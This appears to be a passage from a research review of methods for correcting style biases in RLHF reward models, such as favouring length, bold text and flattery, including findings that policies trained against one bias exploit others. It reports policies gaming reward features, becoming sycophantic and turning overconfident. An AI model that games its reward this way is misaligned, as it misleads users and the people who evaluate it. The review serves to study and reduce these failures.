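Zhang and colleagues also kept all the data and trained a reward model with two output layers, or heads. One head gives a quality score, r_A, and the other gives a format score, r_D. The sum of the two goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, and a second loss pulls them apart:

correlation loss = |ρ(r_A, count)| − ρ(r_D, count)

Here, count is the number of bold words or list markers in an answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The first term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with formatting, and the second is smallest when the format score correlates strongly with it. The format head can therefore learn whatever advantage formatted answers have in the labels, which makes the quality head less likely to learn it. The design follows ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality.

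After training, only one head supplies the reward. Zhang and colleagues write that they used r_D, but this must be a slip. The loss trains r_D to rise with the amount of bold text, so a model that used it would pick the bold version nearly every time. Their model picked the bold version about half the time and remained accurate, which fits r_A, the head they say represents quality.

Bold text is rare, and the correlation is unstable when almost no answer in a batch has any. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs that had bold text and skipped the correlation loss in batches without it. The last column of the table averages the four RewardBench categories, after the researchers removed pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

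| Training | Picks bold | Picks lists | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Two heads for bold, no grouping | 56.0 | – | 76.1 |
| Two heads for bold, with grouping | 54.5 | – | 85.6 |
| Two heads for bold and lists, with grouping | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |

With grouping, the two-head model lost both preferences without becoming less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used it to re-rank eight existing language models, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first and Llama 3 70B from second to fifth. They did not train a policy with the two-head model.

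### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples that count against a feature, such as jargon. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned their reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, to limit the shift toward artificial examples.

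The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew rates and people's fell by half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. But the results differed greatly between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
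| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Before the correction, the reward models picked structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones slightly less often. In every added pair, the answer with the feature is the rejected one, so the training lowers the preference whether or not it was too high. With 100 test pairs per feature, chance could explain the two small increases, but they are in the expected direction. Developers who use this method should first check that the reward model picks answers with the feature more often than people do.

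He et al. built similar pairs for features their trained explainer had helped identify. From 50 answer pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, they arrived at six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording and restating the user's details. They also fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data to see how much of any gain came from more training alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to reward hacking and has a separate category for style.

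| Reward model | Pairs | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | All | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | Style only | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | All | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Style only | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B version | All | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-1.7B version | Style only | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

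Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the overall gain, and the targeted data never beat it on the style pairs. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where it beat ordinary data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. Without ordinary data as a control, researchers can easily credit a retraining method with gains that any extra preference data would have brought.

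One of the six suspected biases is a preference for precise uncertainty ranges and caveats. Many reward models already penalize hedging. Training a reward model to reject these ranges and caveats could increase that penalty, and the increase wouldn't be visible in an overall benchmark score.

RRM and Crome also change how the reward model is trained. RRM is meant to make the model ignore features that don't depend on the prompt. When Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models with a procedure based on RRM, average accuracy rose by 4.2 to 4.8 points on each of three bias benchmarks.

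### Correcting the score for length

Retraining costs data and computing time, and developers may have to repeat it for each new bias. The cheapest alternative is to subtract a length penalty from the finished model's score:

corrected score = r − α × length

Shinoda and colleagues tested a fixed length penalty of α = 0.001 per character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than another needs a raw reward one point higher to tie with it. A fixed penalty is meant for reward models that favor long answers. It would worsen the bias of newer reward models that already penalize verbose math solutions.

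Length regression, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the correction by fitting a smooth curve to the average score at each length. It then subtracts the curve's value at an answer's length from that answer's score. Suppose 100-word answers average 1 point and 300-word answers average 2. A 300-word answer that scored 2.2 drops to 0.2, while a 100-word answer that scored 1.4 drops to 0.4 and now ranks first. The method treats the whole average difference between lengths as bias, so it also removes any part of the difference that comes from longer answers being better.

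### Freezing the neurons that follow style

Shinoda and colleagues compared these two corrections with their own method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), which works inside the network. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded each neuron's activation after the last token. For each of five features (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt), they selected the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with it. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with that neuron's median, so differences in these activations between answers can no longer affect the ranking.

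The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones. GRM-2B is a smaller reward model built on Gemma 2.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
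| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM-2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM-2B | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM-2B | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM-2B | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on Hard, where the correct answer is the plainer one, and lowered it by 29 on Easy, so overall accuracy stayed the same. A reward model that ignored style would score about equally on all three groups, but FsfairX now scores higher on Hard than on Easy. The correction replaced its preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

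With GRM-2B, the same method brought the three scores to within about 3 points of one another, which is close to ideal. Part of GRM-2B's original 86.7% Easy accuracy came from favoring the elaborate answer, which happened to be correct, so a drop in Easy accuracy is not always harmful.

CIRM moved none of these scores by more than 2 points. It avoided a trade-off on this test mainly because it had little effect, although Shinoda and colleagues present the absence of a trade-off as its advantage. It changed about 1.7% of GRM-2B's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. The researchers chose these percentages by tuning on RewardBench, which has few pairs that test formatting preferences, so the tuning may have done little to favor a stronger edit.

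Shinoda and colleagues also used FsfairX to label answers for DPO training of Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval. Length regression shortened the policy's answers by about a fifth. It lowered the ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 47.1% but raised the length-adjusted rate from 37.8% to 43.1%. CIRM left the length almost unchanged and raised both rates slightly, to 51.2% and 39.5%. Shinoda and colleagues consider the lower ordinary win rate a drawback of length regression. But the ordinary rate can rise just because answers are longer, so the length-adjusted gain deserves at least as much weight.

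### Where style signals sit in the network

Shinoda and colleagues also mapped the 1,000 neurons most strongly correlated with each feature. In both reward models, these were mostly in the early layers, which suggests that the network detects style before it processes much of the meaning. The main exception was the set of FsfairX neurons correlated with words shared with the prompt.

The neurons for length were mostly in the query projections, which help determine how strongly the last token draws on each earlier part of the text. Those for other features were often in the up and gate projections, which process one token position at a time. This makes sense because a single position is enough to detect a bold marker but not to measure length.

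These maps show where activity correlates with a feature, but a neuron's activity can correlate with length without affecting the reward. Freezing the selected neurons in FsfairX had only a small effect, which is consistent with this, although the edit was also very small.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues make their correction at the end of the network, in the internal state h that the reward head converts into a score. They first compute a probe, which is the direction that separates answers with a feature from answers without it:

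p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), rescaled to length 1

They then subtract the part of h that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α (p·h) p

The number p·h measures how much of the feature is present in the internal state, and α = 1 removes that part entirely. If the reward head is linear, with score r = w·h + b, the corrected score is

r′ = r − α (p·h)(w·p)

Suppose p·h is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one, and w·p is 0.3. Verbosity then gives the verbose answer a 0.9-point advantage, which the projection removes. If w·p is negative, the projection raises the verbose answer's score instead. The same method can therefore correct both the older reward model that favors verbose solutions and the newer ones that penalize them. Fein and colleagues found that it reduced both kinds of error on math problems.

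The probe for hedging came from copies of the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". After the projection, every reward model favored direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it had ranked wrongly. A fixed bonus for hedging could not produce this pattern. Perhaps the projection removed a general penalty for hedges and left a weaker signal that depends on whether the answer is right.

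The best projection strength varied between reward models. In the test with confidence labels, full projection raised the correlation between the favored label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2. For Skywork-V2-8B, full projection lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in all five models. The direction evidently contains some useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

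Removing these preferences had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe and didn't change with the hedging probe. In best-of-64 sampling, the length probe improved the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five reward models and raised average accuracy on math problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues built a new probe from AlpacaEval prompts for the AlpacaEval test, so a direction learned from math problems may not suit other requests.

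The method did not work on some biases. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward models' bias toward users' wrong suggestions without also reducing their preference for right ones or causing other problems. They put sensitivity to a particular language model's style in the same group because it likely involves many features at once.

### BiasReducer

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes the reward head w and leaves h alone. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

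w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

where C is a direction linked to one attribute and λ is the strength. With λ = 1, this gives exactly the same scores as projecting C out of h. The new parts are the choice of C and λ, and a way to decide which attributes need correcting:

1. A small network learns to represent seven attributes, among them length, formatting, confidence, hedging and emojis. It learns from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites.
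2. For each attribute, C is the direction in which h varies together with that attribute. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit.
3. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This step needs answers and scores but no preference labels.

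The version called BiasReducer-M then combines edits for up to four attributes. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models.

| Benchmark | Before | BiasReducer-M | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

A single edit using the directions from step 2 gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. With directions taken straight from the small network's decoder, the gains were all below 1 point.

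The two largest gains are on RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, where the shorter or plainer answer is always the right choice. A reward model can improve on both by learning to penalize length, as FsfairX did under length regression. The main results don't include Easy comparisons, which would expose such an overcorrection. The gain on JudgeBiasBench and the tests on policies are therefore better evidence for the method.

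For those tests, Liu, Miao and colleagues used GRPO to train each of two policies twice, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before GRPO | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
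| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before GRPO | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward model led to shorter and less sycophantic answers with no loss of judged quality. Best-of-n sampling with up to 256 candidates gave similar results. All of these tests used the same reward model, the one with the largest gain on Arena-StyleConflict (35.8 points), so the effect on policies may be smaller with other reward models.

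### When one bias replaces another

Correcting for one feature leaves the reward for every other feature in place, and training can then exploit those instead. Shinoda and colleagues' results may include a small example. With a length penalty on GRM-2B, answers with more exclamation marks won less often in the labels, but the Gemma policy trained on those labels used more exclamation marks, averaging 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50. This could be chance, because the policy answered only a small set of test questions.

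*Reward Bias Substitution* names this outcome and reports a larger experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
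| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, written answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. GRPO without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers think a policy trained to be brief drops hedges first because they add length and the reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores.

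That explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may give the policy fewer tokens to work out a fact before stating it. In that case, the penalty harmed accuracy directly, and the higher confidence was a separate side effect.

The penalty was also very strong. It took 16 points off a 200-token answer, about 40 times this reward model's average bonus for bold text on a broad mix of prompts. The researchers fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. The experiment is good evidence that a crude length penalty can make a policy overconfident and less accurate, but weaker evidence about corrections that match the size of the measured bias.

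Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, but a length penalty could still increase it if sycophantic answers are shorter. The researchers found such a difference in 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

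### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Benchmarks such as RM-Bench test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. During training, the reward model scores answers written by the policy, and these change as training proceeds.

Removing all the credit for length can make a policy overconfident if the reward model still rewards confident wording. This can happen when the policy's short answers are usually blunt and free of hedges. If a policy sounds equally confident in short and long answers, the correction doesn't change how confident it sounds. A benchmark can confirm that the credit for length is gone, but its result is the same for both policies because it contains neither policy's answers.

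*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. The proof keeps the test set, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every answer the same, and varies only the starting policy. It constructs four starting policies with four different outcomes:

- quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes
- quality improves, but another unwanted feature changes too
- another unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve
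- quality falls with no change in the other unwanted features, because the correction went too far

The third outcome is bias substitution. Any score calculated only from the test set must be the same in all four cases, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every test answer.

The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, and its four cases use a simple setting with linear rewards and normally distributed features. It shows that a fixed test can't guarantee a successful correction, but not how often corrections fail in practice or that benchmark scores are uninformative.

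According to a companion theorem, evaluators can tell the four outcomes apart if they also examine answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which depend on how quality and the other features change between those two policies. The theorem assumes that evaluators can measure true quality and have a complete list of the unwanted features. With an incomplete list, they can rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

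The researchers recommend four steps for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

1. Use the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, and check whether the answers become more correct.
2. Measure other features of those answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how the correction changes the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β.
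4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

They applied part of this to length regression, using best-of-n with five reward models. When they pooled AlpacaEval answers across prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. With one reward model, accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points.

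### Thirty published corrections

The same paper surveys 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and concludes that none reports enough evidence to establish a clean success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one reported or repeated test | 5 |
| Quality of the policy's answers improved, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No measurement of how the correction changed the quality of a policy's answers | 13 |

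Two of the five are in the first row only because of the researchers' own repeat tests. One is Fein and colleagues' projection, even though the two papers share several authors. That method still improved results for four of the five reward models. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the resulting policies.

The "None" for clean successes makes the evidence look worse than it is. A method counts as a clean success only if it improves quality without changing any other unwanted feature and its developers measured all those features. Some methods in the 12 works in the second row may have improved quality without such changes, but their developers didn't record it. A method that improves quality can also be worth using even if it slightly increases the number of exclamation marks.

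BiasReducer, which the survey did not cover, meets more of the recommended standard than most of the surveyed works. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained policies from two model families and measured quality, length, verbosity and sycophancy in the resulting answers. Sycophancy fell along with verbosity, which is evidence against one likely form of substitution, in which a policy becomes more sycophantic as it becomes less verbose. BiasReducer can also directly edit the reward for confidence, which a length penalty cannot do.

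But its GRPO results don't include stated confidence or accuracy on factual questions, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. A general quality grade may not reveal a decline in either, because a judge can miss a confident factual error. Repeating the GRPO runs on TriviaQA, with the policy stating its confidence in each answer, would measure both directly.
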